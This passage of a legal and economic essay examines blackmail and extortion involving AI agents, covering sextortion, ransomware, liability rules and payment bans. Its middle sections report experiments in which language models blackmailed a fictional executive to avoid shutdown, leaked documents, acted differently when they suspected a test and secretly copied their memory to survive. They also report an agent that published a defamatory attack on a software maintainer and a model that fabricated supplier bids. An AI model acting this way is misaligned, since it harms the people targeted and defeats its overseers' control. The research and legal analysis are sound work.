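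Some of the growth may come from better reporting. The REPORT Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) gives 13,842 reports of financial sextortion for the first half of 2024 and 23,593 for the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the yearly totals leaves roughly 22,000 for the second half of 2024 and 26,000 for the second half of 2025. The largest jump therefore came in the second half of 2024, the year the law passed. Reports have kept rising since, but more slowly.

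These figures also don't show how much of the work AI agents do. Sextortion was growing before agents could hold a long conversation, so the increase is not evidence that agents caused it.

Many of the victims are teenage boys. Offenders typically use a fake account to persuade a boy to send a sexual image, then immediately demand money. This fits Mowshowitz's prediction that blackmailers would create secrets as well as find them. Offenders also steal existing images. In August 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were breaking into the social media accounts of adults and children to steal intimate pictures, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users* (2026).

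The worst harm is death by suicide. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have died by suicide after financial sextortion. *The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an older FBI figure of at least 20 suicides among minors between October 2021 and March 2023, a period with more than 13,000 reports. These counts cover only deaths that the authorities know about, so they can't be turned into a rate. Families may never learn about the threats, and the FBI points out that shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help.

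NCMEC tells children to get help before deciding whether to pay, because paying "rarely stops blackmail", though it gives no figure for this. If NCMEC is right, children fare much worse than the organisations that Meurs and colleagues studied, where negotiations seldom continued after payment. Blackmail that continues after the victim pays would fit Fletcher's view of blackmail as lasting domination.

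Offenders may have little reason to fear the police. In June 2026 the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI, 2026) had four agents trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims in that state alone before they could pursue the offenders.

Victims can also lose money to people who offer to help. In October 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, sued a company that sold help to sextortion victims. The agency alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

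### Fabricated images and invented breaches

Offenders don't always need a real image. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a training sheet for people who work with victims, defines sextortion to include pictures that are "real, stolen, or AI-generated".

It isn't clear what share of sextortion relies on AI-generated images. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI. At least 182,000 others involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC doesn't report how many of those offenders then demanded money, so the share can't be calculated from these figures.

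Fabricated images are still a useful test of the theories. The person pictured did nothing that a private fine could deter, and the blackmailer spends almost nothing on making the image. As with the fake picture of A drinking whiskey, paying conceals no true information. The remaining harms are the victim's fear and the money the blackmailer takes. Such threats are ordinary extortion and don't bear on the paradox, but they show that a threat can do most of its damage without the harms that three of the four groups of theories emphasise.

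Companies also face extortion based on false claims. Security Point Break (2026) reports that a group called 0APT opened a leak site in January 2026 and immediately named more than 200 organisations as victims. Researchers found that the group had largely exaggerated or fabricated the breaches, and the scheme required no hacking. A fake picture frightens a teenager who knows at once that it is fake, but the harm to companies looks more like wasted money, because they have to pay for an investigation to find out whether they have lost anything.

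### What the record leaves out

Victims who pay usually keep quiet, and leak sites tend to omit them. GuidePoint Security's *Q1 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) explains that almost all ransomware groups offer to keep victims off the site, or remove them, in exchange for payment. TITAN's 24 listings are therefore mainly a record of companies that hadn't paid, and they could represent most of its victims or very few. Some groups also exaggerate how much of a company they attacked.

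Official totals can be far too low. Ransomware victims reported about $32 million in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, while Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments worldwide. The FBI says that some victims report no loss, that its figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and that it excludes attacks reported directly to field offices.

Blackmail over traditional secrets, such as affairs, debts or crimes, hardly appears in the recorded cases, although most of the theories were designed to explain it. The FBI lists 89,129 complaints of extortion in 2025, with losses of $122 million, but it has no separate category for this kind of blackmail.

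Most of the investigators also have something to sell. Clark recommends the kind of threat detection that Sysdig provides. An analyst at Positive Technologies, which described TITAN's ransom calculator to the Russian newspaper, recommended two of the company's own products in the same statement. Anthropic's position is more mixed, because its accounts advertise its ability to catch criminals but also show criminals using its product. These interests don't make the reports false, but they do make dramatic cases more likely to be published than dull ones. JadePuffer's basic mistakes are more believable because they make the case less dramatic.

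### The theories against the evidence

| Theory | What it predicted | What the record shows | What is unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail wastes resources | Harm follows what both sides spend on searching, bargaining and protection | JadePuffer destroyed data that it could not give back. 0APT gave over 200 organisations a false claim to check. Some sextortion victims paid for help that, according to the FTC, was not what the seller promised | Operators' costs, spending on protection, and what people give up out of fear |
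| Blackmail leads to overenforcement | Cheap searches bring penalties out of proportion to the harm that victims have done | Sextortion mostly punishes conduct that harmed nobody. TITAN alleges tax evasion, but no independent source has confirmed it | Whether fear of blackmail prevents any wrongdoing |
| Blackmail harms third parties | Payment stops people from learning things they would want to know | TITAN offers silence about alleged tax crimes. Customers and donors are at risk because criminals have their data | How many crimes and data thefts stay hidden after a payment |
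| Blackmail wrongs the victim | Harm follows how many people a threat frightens and how badly, even if they refuse to pay | People under 20 report the smallest losses, yet dozens of teenage boys have died. A fabricated image can be used in the same way as a real one | Distress among people who never report a threat |

The theories differ most clearly in how well they fit the sextortion of teenagers. If the harm were mainly wasted resources, this crime would be a minor nuisance, because the average reported loss is $115 and offenders do very little searching. Under the overenforcement theory, it is wrong only as a badly set fine, even though the offender arranged the "offence" to charge for it. Levy's fear-based account fits much better.

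It fits companies less well. An organisation can't be frightened, although the people who run it can, and much of the damage consists of lost data and the cost of investigating. The third-party theories fit only slightly better, because they concern people who are denied information when the victim pays. The problem for customers in these cases is that strangers have read their records and may blackmail them next.

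Reporting bias also tilts the evidence toward the victim theories, whatever their merits. Victims and their parents file many of the complaints, and they learn from the threat that something is wrong. An employer whose bookkeeper is paying a blackmailer to keep her thefts hidden doesn't know there is anything to report, so all of these figures could miss a large amount of harm to third parties.

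## When no person decides to make the threat

Blackmail laws assume that somebody intends to gain by making a threat. An AI agent can send a threat that no person wrote, approved or knew about. How well the law copes depends on what the operator asked for and why the agent made the threat. Three cases need different treatment:

- An operator orders extortion, and the agent carries it out.
- An operator sets a lawful goal, such as raising revenue, and the agent makes threats to reach it.
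- An agent threatens someone to avoid being shut down, or to protect the task it was given.

The person who used Claude Code against 17 organisations ordered the extortion. There is less evidence about agents with lawful goals, and it comes from simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a simulated vending-machine business, with an average final balance of $11,182, while fabricating bids from suppliers. Fabricating bids is not extortion, but the result suggests that an agent pursuing an ordinary profit may turn to dishonest methods. Researchers have looked much more closely at agents that threaten people to protect themselves.

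### The executive's affair

In June 2025 Anthropic published a set of experiments called "Agentic Misalignment", which Salib (2025) describes in detail in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The researchers tested 16 language models from several developers. They invented a company and told each model that the company had bought it to handle email on its own. The model could read the company's email archive and send messages. In some versions it also had a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

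The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an extramarital affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind, so persuasion looked hopeless.

Five leading models, each from a different company, attempted blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 at 96%. In one run, a Claude model threatened to send details of the affair to "all relevant parties" and told Kyle, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

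The researchers changed the scenario to see what caused the blackmail. None of the models blackmailed anyone when they faced no threat of replacement, but blackmail rates stayed high when the replacement would have the same goals as the model. Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't verify Kyle's assurance about the new system's priorities.

Models also acted against the company when their own survival wasn't at stake. In another scenario, the company had turned away from the goal the model was given, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates from 4% to 100% of runs.

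The researchers also asked models to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real, and the models blackmailed less often in the runs where they suspected a test.

### Smaller and newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* repeated the experiment with seven smaller models, ranging from 8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The blackmail rate depended on the model's family rather than its size. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed Kyle in 28% of runs, while Llama 3.1 70B, about six times as large, did so in 3%. Gemma usually identified the opportunity to coerce Kyle, but did not act on it in 71% of those runs.

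Telling the smaller models to behave safely cut blackmail by about 45% to 55%, which matches the effect on leading models, according to the study. Halving a rate of 96% would still leave blackmail in nearly half of runs.

The study also found that smaller models used blackmail only when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. It presents this as a replication of Anthropic's result, but according to Salib, the larger models often blackmailed Kyle without any conflict of goals.

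According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour in earlier models came mostly from their initial training on text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. That safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

Anthropic first tried training a model on good behaviour in situations very similar to the test. Across three tests, including the blackmail one, this cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Anthropic thinks these examples are more likely to improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations because they are so different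 from the test.

There is reason to be cautious about the perfect scores, because the models may have suspected they were being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, the first model on that list, in which the company withheld the full results because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which normally had a blackmail rate of 0%. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the rate rose to about 7%. The intervention may change more than the model's suspicions, so 7% isn't a clean estimate of how often it would resort to blackmail in a real company.

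| Model | Runs with blackmail | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Salib |
| Lowest of five leading models in 2025 | 79% | Salib |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, or about 7% with awareness of the test suppressed | Lynch and colleagues |
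| Claude models since Haiku 4.5 | 0% | Anthropic |

Differences between model families suggest that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's size. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but an operator can still choose a model whose developer has not done so.

### What a contrived scenario can show

The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except to blackmail someone or be replaced. The scenario shows that a model can find a secret, see how to use it and write a clear threat without anyone suggesting blackmail. Because researchers can change one fact at a time, it also helps show what triggers the behaviour.

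Salib accepts that the 96% rate doesn't predict how often agents will blackmail people at work, and expects that many of the models would have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't ruled it out. A forecast also needs to estimate how often such situations arise. Suppose, for illustration, that companies run a million email agents and one in 100,000 meets a situation like Kyle's each year. Those ten situations would lead to nine or ten cases of blackmail at a rate of 96%, and probably one or none at 7%.

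The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the evidence of autonomy disappears once readers see the instructions, which often give a model conflicting objectives. It adds that safety researchers have an incentive to find frightening behaviour because dull results don't attract funding or headlines.

The models also blackmailed Kyle when they had no explicit goal, so conflicting objectives can't be the whole explanation. But a researcher put the affair, the deadline and the failed appeals in the same archive. Real agents will seldom find all three together, although companies often replace models, and work mailboxes can contain evidence of affairs, as the Enron emails did.

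The tests could also understate the risk. If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, a low score may partly reflect their ability to recognise a test.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to the library's code. He rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution.

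The agent looked into his past work, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It invented some of the details. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents with broad permissions on their own computers. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and supervised it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the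 agent running for six days afterwards.

The agent's personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh's earlier post on the account's activity found that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. Such long activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who chose the target, because a person could have given the order and left the agent running. Before the operator came forward, the Internet Governance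 Project asked whether a person had prompted the agent to react angrily. The only answer so far comes from the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny it.

The attack was closer to defamation than to blackmail, because the post contained invented details and the agent made no threat. It published the post straight away, and there is no sign that it offered to take the post down if Shambaugh changed his mind. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, and Lynch and colleagues also describe the post as an attempt to coerce him, but the agent didn't offer to stay silent in return. If it had, the lack of a demand for money wouldn't have ruled out blackmail, which can involve a demand for anything of value. Getting code into software that people download about 130 million times a month could well be valuable to a programmer.

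The agent could easily have blackmailed Shambaugh by sending him a draft and offering to delete it if he accepted the code. American laws that punish only demands for property wouldn't cover that. They wouldn't cover the threats to Kyle either, since the models demanded only that he cancel a shutdown. Laws that follow the Model Penal Code's coercion offence would fit both cases better.

An agent can also protect itself without threatening anyone. In a simulation that Lynch and colleagues based on the Shambaugh incident, an operator told a Gemini model to wind up its work and shut down. The model copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it made a secret one.

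### Can an agent intend a threat?

Salib argues that the transcripts from Anthropic's experiments look like evidence of intent. GPT-4.5 wrote that its best strategic move was to use Kyle's "sensitive personal situation", weighed the risks of acting unethically, and then drafted the threat. A court would treat similar notes by a human blackmailer as close to a confession.

Salib argues that the models' behaviour is easiest to explain as the pursuit of a goal, without claiming that they have experiences or true intentions. The models made threats when threats could prevent their replacement, but not when nobody planned to replace them. This comparison doesn't rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their answers.

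Even if a court accepted that an agent had intent, the agent would be hard to punish. Salib suggests giving AI systems legal duties of their own, as the law does with corporations. But corporations have assets to lose and people who want to protect those assets, while the agent that wrote to Schneier claimed to have $4.75. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that fines or social disapproval would work on an AI agent as they do on people.

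Kolt cites another approach from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argue that courts can ascribe intentions to such a program or judge its conduct by an objective standard. A court could ask whether a reasonable person would read the email to Kyle as a threat made to obtain something. If so, the court could hold the people behind the program responsible without deciding what the model intended. This approach suits a claim for damages better than a prosecution, which could send people to prison for an intention they never had.

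### Agency law and its limits

The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and lawyers. Kolt applies them to an example in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which customers to approach or what methods to use. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably, follow only lawful instructions and sometimes ask for clarification. Blackmailing customers would clearly exceed the agent's authority.

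That conclusion may not help victims. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal, the person an agent acts for, isn't liable for what the agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. Agency law may therefore be least useful when an AI agent acts most independently.

Agency law may not apply to AI agents at all. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though only "at present". Kolt therefore uses agency law mainly to identify problems. One is that the agent may have information its user lacks. An operator who hasn't read the company's mail won't know that the agent has found evidence of an affair there, and an agent that works much faster than a person is hard to monitor. Kolt concludes that governing agents will require new technical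 and legal infrastructure, including clearer rules on liability.

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They regard AI agents as software and would control them mainly through software design, with agency law as a guide to the harms designers should prevent. Much of this control would come from APIs, the interfaces programs use to request services from each other. They would also train agents to be loyal to their users and avoid conflicts of interest, and have them explain their actions so that users could prevent or correct mistakes. They think existing governance will be enough if this kind of training keeps improving.

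This approach should work well for online shopping, where a restaurant's API can reject an order for a thousand pizzas. Blackmail is harder to stop because an email service delivers a threat like any other message. Loyalty might have protected Kyle, who worked for the company that used the agent, but it wouldn't protect a stranger whom an agent blackmails to make money for its operator. Explanations help only if somebody reads them, and MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask.

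### Which rule fits which case

Existing criminal law covers an operator who orders extortion. The agent is a tool, and a general plan to threaten strangers is enough to show intent, even if the operator never chose the individual victims. The hard part is finding the operator and proving what instructions they gave.

If the operator set a lawful goal, criminal liability should depend on what the operator knew. An operator who reads the agent's threats and lets it continue for the money has arguably adopted the plan, and a court could infer intent from then on. An operator who never looked may still have been reckless, by consciously ignoring a serious risk, or negligent, by missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Neither is normally enough for a crime that requires an intention to gain by threats. To punish reckless operators, a legislature would probably need to create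 a separate offence, which might cover someone who gives an agent access to private mailboxes and tells it to make money by any means.

Negligence is more useful when victims sue for damages. Suppose a sales agent sends ten threats a month, each of which does $500 of harm, and a filter costing $1,000 a month would stop eight of them. The filter would prevent $4,000 of harm a month, so an operator who doesn't install it is negligent. If the operator does install it, the victims of the other two threats can't recover damages, because the operator has taken reasonable care.

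Strict liability, which requires no fault, would compensate those two victims as well and discourage people from running agents that do more harm than they earn. Employers already often have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Applying the same rule to AI agents would avoid the question of whether the agent or the operator intended the threat. At a minimum, the operator should have to return any money the agent obtained by threats, since an innocent operator has no better claim to it than a guilty one.

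When an agent makes threats to protect itself, the operator usually gains nothing and may be among the victims, as Kyle's company was. If the operator used the model as its developer intended, the developer is often a better target for a lawsuit. Anthropic said the blackmail occurred because its safety training had failed to remove the behaviour. The Internet Governance Project wants AI safety research renamed "software liability research" and focused on how particular products fail and who should pay. It notes that an American debate about software liability 25 years ago ended with as little liability as possible, so making developers pay may require new law.

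Operators should share the liability if they weaken a model's safeguards, give it a combative personality or ignore warning signs. In the Shambaugh case, the operator is the more obvious defendant because they switched between models from several companies, told the agent to respond without asking and left it running after the attack. Shambaugh wants operators to be liable. He also wants a way to trace agents to their owners, because he can't sue an operator whose name he doesn't know.

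## Legal deterrents: punishing threats, limiting payments, protecting victims

A legal deterrent has to change one of the terms in the profit condition, q × P > c + s. Prison and fines raise s, the expected punishment. A ban on paying lowers q, the share of victims who pay. Laws that make exposure less likely or less harmful lower P, the sum that victims will pay. A prison term adds less expected punishment per victim as an operator threatens more people, but a law that halves what each victim will pay has the same effect on each payment regardless of the number of victims.

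### One sentence for many threats

In Landes and Posner's model, the government saves money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) explains why this may work less well when the punishment is prison.

The first years in prison may hurt more than later ones, because of the stigma and brutality, and because people care less about the distant future. If so, doubling a sentence less than doubles its deterrent effect, and it may be better to spend money on catching more offenders.

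An AI agent adds to the problem because one sentence has to cover many more threats. If p is the chance of conviction, F is what the sentence costs the operator in money terms, and n is the number of people threatened, the expected punishment per victim is

p × F / n

If the sentence is fixed, the punishment per victim shrinks as the number of victims grows. An operator who already faces the maximum sentence has no legal reason to stop, except that another victim might go to the police.

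A court could instead count each victim separately. Suppose it adds a week in prison for each one, a week in prison is as bad for the operator as losing $1,000, and the police catch 10% of operators. (The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative.) The expected punishment is then $100 per victim, whether the operator has 50 victims or 2,600. But 2,600 weeks is 50 years, about as long as anyone can serve. An operator with 100,000 victims would be sentenced to more than 1,900 years but could serve only about 50, so the expected punishment would fall to $2.60 per victim.

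If each victim added one day to the sentence, the scale would extend to about 18,000 victims, but someone who blackmailed ten people would serve only ten days. A scale that rises steeply and then flattens would avoid this, though it would add much less time for the ten-thousandth victim than for the first.

Confiscating the operator's earnings scales better. If the police catch 10% of operators and courts take everything they made, operators lose 10% of their earnings on average, whether the money came from 50 people or a million. But to wipe out the profit, courts would have to take ten times what an operator earned, and few operators will have that much. Polinsky and Shavell would use fines up to the limit of the offender's wealth before any prison time. A fine only moves money from one person to another, while prison is expensive to run and the prisoner's suffering doesn't directly benefit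 anyone.

American prosecutors can charge separate threatening messages as separate crimes under section 875(d), though judges may let the sentences run at the same time. Spain has no specific offence of sextortion, so its courts combine several other offences. *Sextortion as a multi-offensive criminal phenomenon* (2026) looks at how the combination depends on the offender's aim, how he got the images and the victim's situation, especially if the victim is a child. Combining offences allows more charges for each victim, but it doesn't raise the maximum time one person can serve.

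A court that counts victims must also decide who qualifies as one. Under Levy's theory, it should count everyone the agent frightened, including people who refused to pay. Lindgren would have reason to add the betrayed spouses and employers. The waste theory gives no reason to count people, because the sentence would depend on what the operator and the targets spent.

### Criminal and civil sanctions

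Victims can sometimes sue a blackmailer as well as report him. *Civil and criminal sanctions against blackmail* (Gomez and Ganuza, 2002) analyzes the economics of both kinds of sanction, and Miceli cites it on the credibility of blackmail threats. Credibility matters here because civil law can change what victims get for paying, and therefore how much they will pay.

Civil law reduces the amount a victim should pay for silence by refusing to enforce the blackmailer's promise to keep quiet. If exposure would cost A $1,000 (L), and the chance of exposure is 60% after a refusal (r) and 20% after payment (k), A should pay up to $400 under the earlier formula, (r − k) × L. If courts enforced the promise and k fell to zero, A should pay up to $600.

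Letting A sue to get the money back also gives B a reason to keep his promise, which makes his silence worth more. A won't want a lawsuit while it might reveal the secret, but once B publishes, A has nothing left to protect and can sue. Isenbergh noticed the same effect in the criminal ban. Dropping the right to a refund for this reason would be a mistake, but the right probably deters blackmail less than it seems to.

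An order forbidding publication is more promising, because it lowers r. The law firm Kingsley Napley says victims in England may be able to sue for harassment or misuse of private information. It warns that the police may be slow or may not investigate at all, and that victims don't control a criminal case once it begins. A civil claim gives them more control, but they have to pay for it and find somebody to sue.

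Victims would struggle to collect damages from an anonymous operator on another continent. Even an operator with a known address may have only $50,000 to divide among 10,000 victims, or $5 each. Damages work better against a company that is liable for its agent's threats and has money to lose. Deterring operators who set out to extort still requires prison sentences.

Economists have also asked whether the law should punish the person who pays. *The social cost of blackmail* (Yerokhin, 2011) models a bargain in which neither side knows exactly what silence is worth to the other. A blackmailer who names the price asks for too much, which gives the law a reason to penalise him. A victim who makes the first offer tends to offer too little, and punishing that offer would make matters worse. This is a rare economic defence of the second paradox, the rule that the victim may propose the deal but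 the blackmailer may not. However, the argument considers only the two people in the bargain, while the case for banning payments rests on how they affect others.

### Why one payment harms the next victim

A company that would lose $500,000 by refusing has good reason to pay $200,000 and no reason to consider what the criminals do next with the money. The payment covers six more attempts if each costs $30,000, or 40 if automation cuts the cost to $5,000. Some of those attempts will succeed, and other companies will bear the loss.

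Victims would refuse to pay more often if they could all agree to refuse, because criminals would then give up on unprofitable attacks. But victims can't make such an agreement with strangers who haven't been attacked yet. A ban on payment is meant to take the place of that agreement.

The less an attempt costs, the more victims must obey the ban to make extortion unprofitable. If a paying victim yields $200,000 and an attempt costs $30,000, attempts are profitable when more than 15% of victims pay. At $5,000 per attempt, the threshold falls to 2.5%. The table assumes that 25% of victims would pay if the law allowed it, and ignores punishment.

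| Cost of an attempt | Share of victims who must pay for criminals to break even | Share of would-be payers who must obey a ban |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 15% | 40% |
| $5,000 | 2.5% | 90% |
| $500 | 0.25% | 99% |

A moderately effective ban on payments would have been enough to stop expensive attacks, but cheap attacks can stay profitable even if only a few victims break the law and pay. Criminals can also lower their demands, which would tempt some victims who would otherwise obey the ban to pay secretly.

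A ban on payments would be even harder to apply to individuals. In the earlier example, an operator with a supply of stolen mailboxes needs only one owner in 500 to pay. If one in 50 would pay without a ban, nine-tenths of those people would have to obey it to bring payments down to that level. The authorities would have to find payments that both sides want to hide, and then prosecute frightened victims for making them.

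The waste theory supports payment bans most clearly, since less hush money means less searching for secrets and fewer break-ins. The third-party theories support them too, because someone who can't buy silence is less able to hide a secret from a spouse or an employer. The choice is harder for anyone who thinks blackmail wrongs the victim. A ban may prevent future threats, but it does so by taking an option away from current victims.

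### Where governments restrict payments

On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed that it would ban the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, from paying ransomware gangs. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will go into the forthcoming National Security Bill. The government is also offering £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves.

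The plan is weaker than earlier versions. According to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026), officials once wanted every victim to report an attack and to get a licence before paying. Now only medium and large organisations will have to report, within 72 hours of discovering an attack and again after 28 days. Victims outside the ban will disclose payments only after making them, too late for anyone to block them. Payments that breach sanctions are already illegal, but Britain opened its first investigation into a suspected breach of its cyber sanctions only this year.

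The ban's main difficulty is that it covers only some organisations. If it covers 20% of them, all of those obey, and 25% of the rest pay, then 20% of all victims still pay, well above the 15% at which even a $30,000 attempt breaks even. Criminals who can't tell which organisations the ban covers will keep attacking all of them, including hospitals. The government doesn't intend to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators, for security reasons. Martin reports that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter such attackers.

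Criminals who can tell whether the ban covers a victim may go elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion article published before the announcement, predicts that they would turn to private companies, suppliers and smaller firms with weaker defences. An AI agent that has read a victim's files should easily be able to work out whether the ban applies. But by then the criminals have already broken in, so they may as well demand payment.

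Since 2022, North Carolina and Florida have barred state and local public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina's law also stops them from communicating with the attackers. Private companies in both states may still pay, which is the same gap as in the British plan.

Since May 2025, Australia has instead required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransomware and cyber extortion payments within 72 hours. The law limits how the authorities can use the reports, so that companies have less to fear from being honest. The duty barely changes q, because paying is still legal, but it raises s if the reports help the police trace the money.

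It is hard to tell whether any of these laws reduce attacks. Coveware's clients became far less likely to pay between 2019 and 2025, even though private companies in most countries remained free to pay, so a fall in payments after a ban could have happened without it. A better test would compare attacks on public bodies in states with and without a ban, but criminals often attack whoever has a weak system and may not know the state's law.

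The evidence on the British plan is mainly opinion. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) found that 72% of respondents supported the targeted ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covers. Support was higher among respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure (82%) than among others (69%), although they would lose the option to pay. The survey received only about 230 responses, all from people who chose to take part.

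### When a ban hurts the victim

Some victims can't afford to refuse a ransom demand. Suppose a hospital would lose $5 million by refusing and could recover everything by paying $200,000. A ban on payments would cost it an extra $4.8 million per attack. For hospitals as a group to come out ahead, attacks on them would have to fall by more than 96%. For companies that would lose $300,000 by refusing the same demand, attacks would have to fall by only a little more than a third. These figures leave out the benefit to everyone else when gangs earn less. They also assume that paying works, which is more realistic for locked files than for stolen secrets.

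Several respondents to the consultation wanted exceptions for extreme cases, such as hospitals and schools. An exception helps the hospital that is under attack today, but criminals also learn that they can get paid if they do enough damage. A government that wants the deterrent therefore has to refuse exceptions even in the most painful cases.

TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that the Home Office recognised the danger to very small firms, which can't afford specialist insurance or experts to clean up after an attack. Guy Segal of the security company Sygnia calls a blanket refusal to pay "a privilege that governments can afford". Sygnia's negotiators expect some criminals to respond with more aggressive or personal threats. An AI agent that has already searched the company's email could find material for such threats, and an executive who can't use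 company money may then have to consider paying personally.

Other victims will pay secretly. They then can't report the attack to the police without admitting the payment, so a ban meant to reduce q may also reduce s.

If paying is illegal, a secret payment also gives the blackmailer something new to threaten the victim with. Suppose a company illegally pays $200,000 and the penalty is $1 million. The criminals have proof of the payment and can threaten to report it to the authorities. The company may pay again to hide the first payment, even if the stolen files no longer matter. This is a realistic worry, since the gang ALPHV has already reported a victim to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

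The law could remove that threat by promising not to penalise anyone who reports a payment within, say, a month. But people who expect forgiveness have less reason to obey the ban. A compromise would be to reduce the penalty for those who report by enough that they are better off confessing than paying again.

Britain has been slow to settle these details. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, respondents to the consultation worried about "revictimising victims" and about banks that process a payment and later discover it was illegal. In 2025 the government said it would work out proportionate penalties with industry. Penalising banks and professional negotiators would spare victims and give blackmailers less to threaten them with, but it would do little to stop people who send cryptocurrency themselves.

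### Making it safer to report

Unlike a robbery victim, a blackmail victim who calls the police may bring about the exposure he was trying to prevent, because officers, lawyers and perhaps people in a courtroom will hear the secret. Blackmailers rely on this, and it keeps s low.

Confidential reporting can have a large effect when one operator has many victims. Suppose an agent threatens 10,000 people, and each report gives the police an independent one in 1,000 chance of identifying the operator. If 1% of victims report, the police have about a 10% chance of identifying the operator. If 10% report, the chance is 63%. In practice, many reports would lead to the same dead end, so the improvement would be smaller. But confidential reporting is still one of the few deterrents that could grow stronger as an operator adds victims.

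English law gives blackmail victims some protection from being named. The law firm Kingsley Napley says that victims' anonymity "is not automatically guaranteed" in criminal blackmail cases. Spear's, a magazine for wealthy readers, says that victims are generally entitled to anonymity at common law, but that their rights can be overlooked unless somebody argues for them forcefully. These accounts are consistent if judges usually grant anonymity when someone asks for it. A guarantee would still be better for victims who are deciding whether to call the police. Parliament could provide one by making anonymity automatic and allowing judges to lift it.

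Victims whose secret is an offence need protection from punishment as well as anonymity. Suppose that exposure would cost someone a $2,000 fine for a minor tax violation and $1,000 worth of embarrassment. If the authorities promise not to punish minor wrongdoing revealed by a blackmail report, the most the victim should pay falls from $3,000 to $1,000. The victim also becomes more likely to report.

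Immunity for victims who report their blackmailers fits Landes and Posner's point that nobody wants every minor rule fully enforced. Society loses almost nothing by forgiving a violation that inspectors would have ignored. But a bookkeeper who could escape punishment for a serious wrong such as theft by reporting her blackmailer would have a strong reason to arrange her own blackmail, perhaps by a friend, and her employer would object to the immunity. A workable rule would cover only minor offences and would still require the person to pay any tax owed and return any stolen money.

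The argument for immunity is easiest to make when the victim is a teenager. In some American states, a boy who sends a sexual picture of himself may technically break the law against child abuse images. Threatening to prosecute him protects nobody and gives the blackmailer another threat to use against him.

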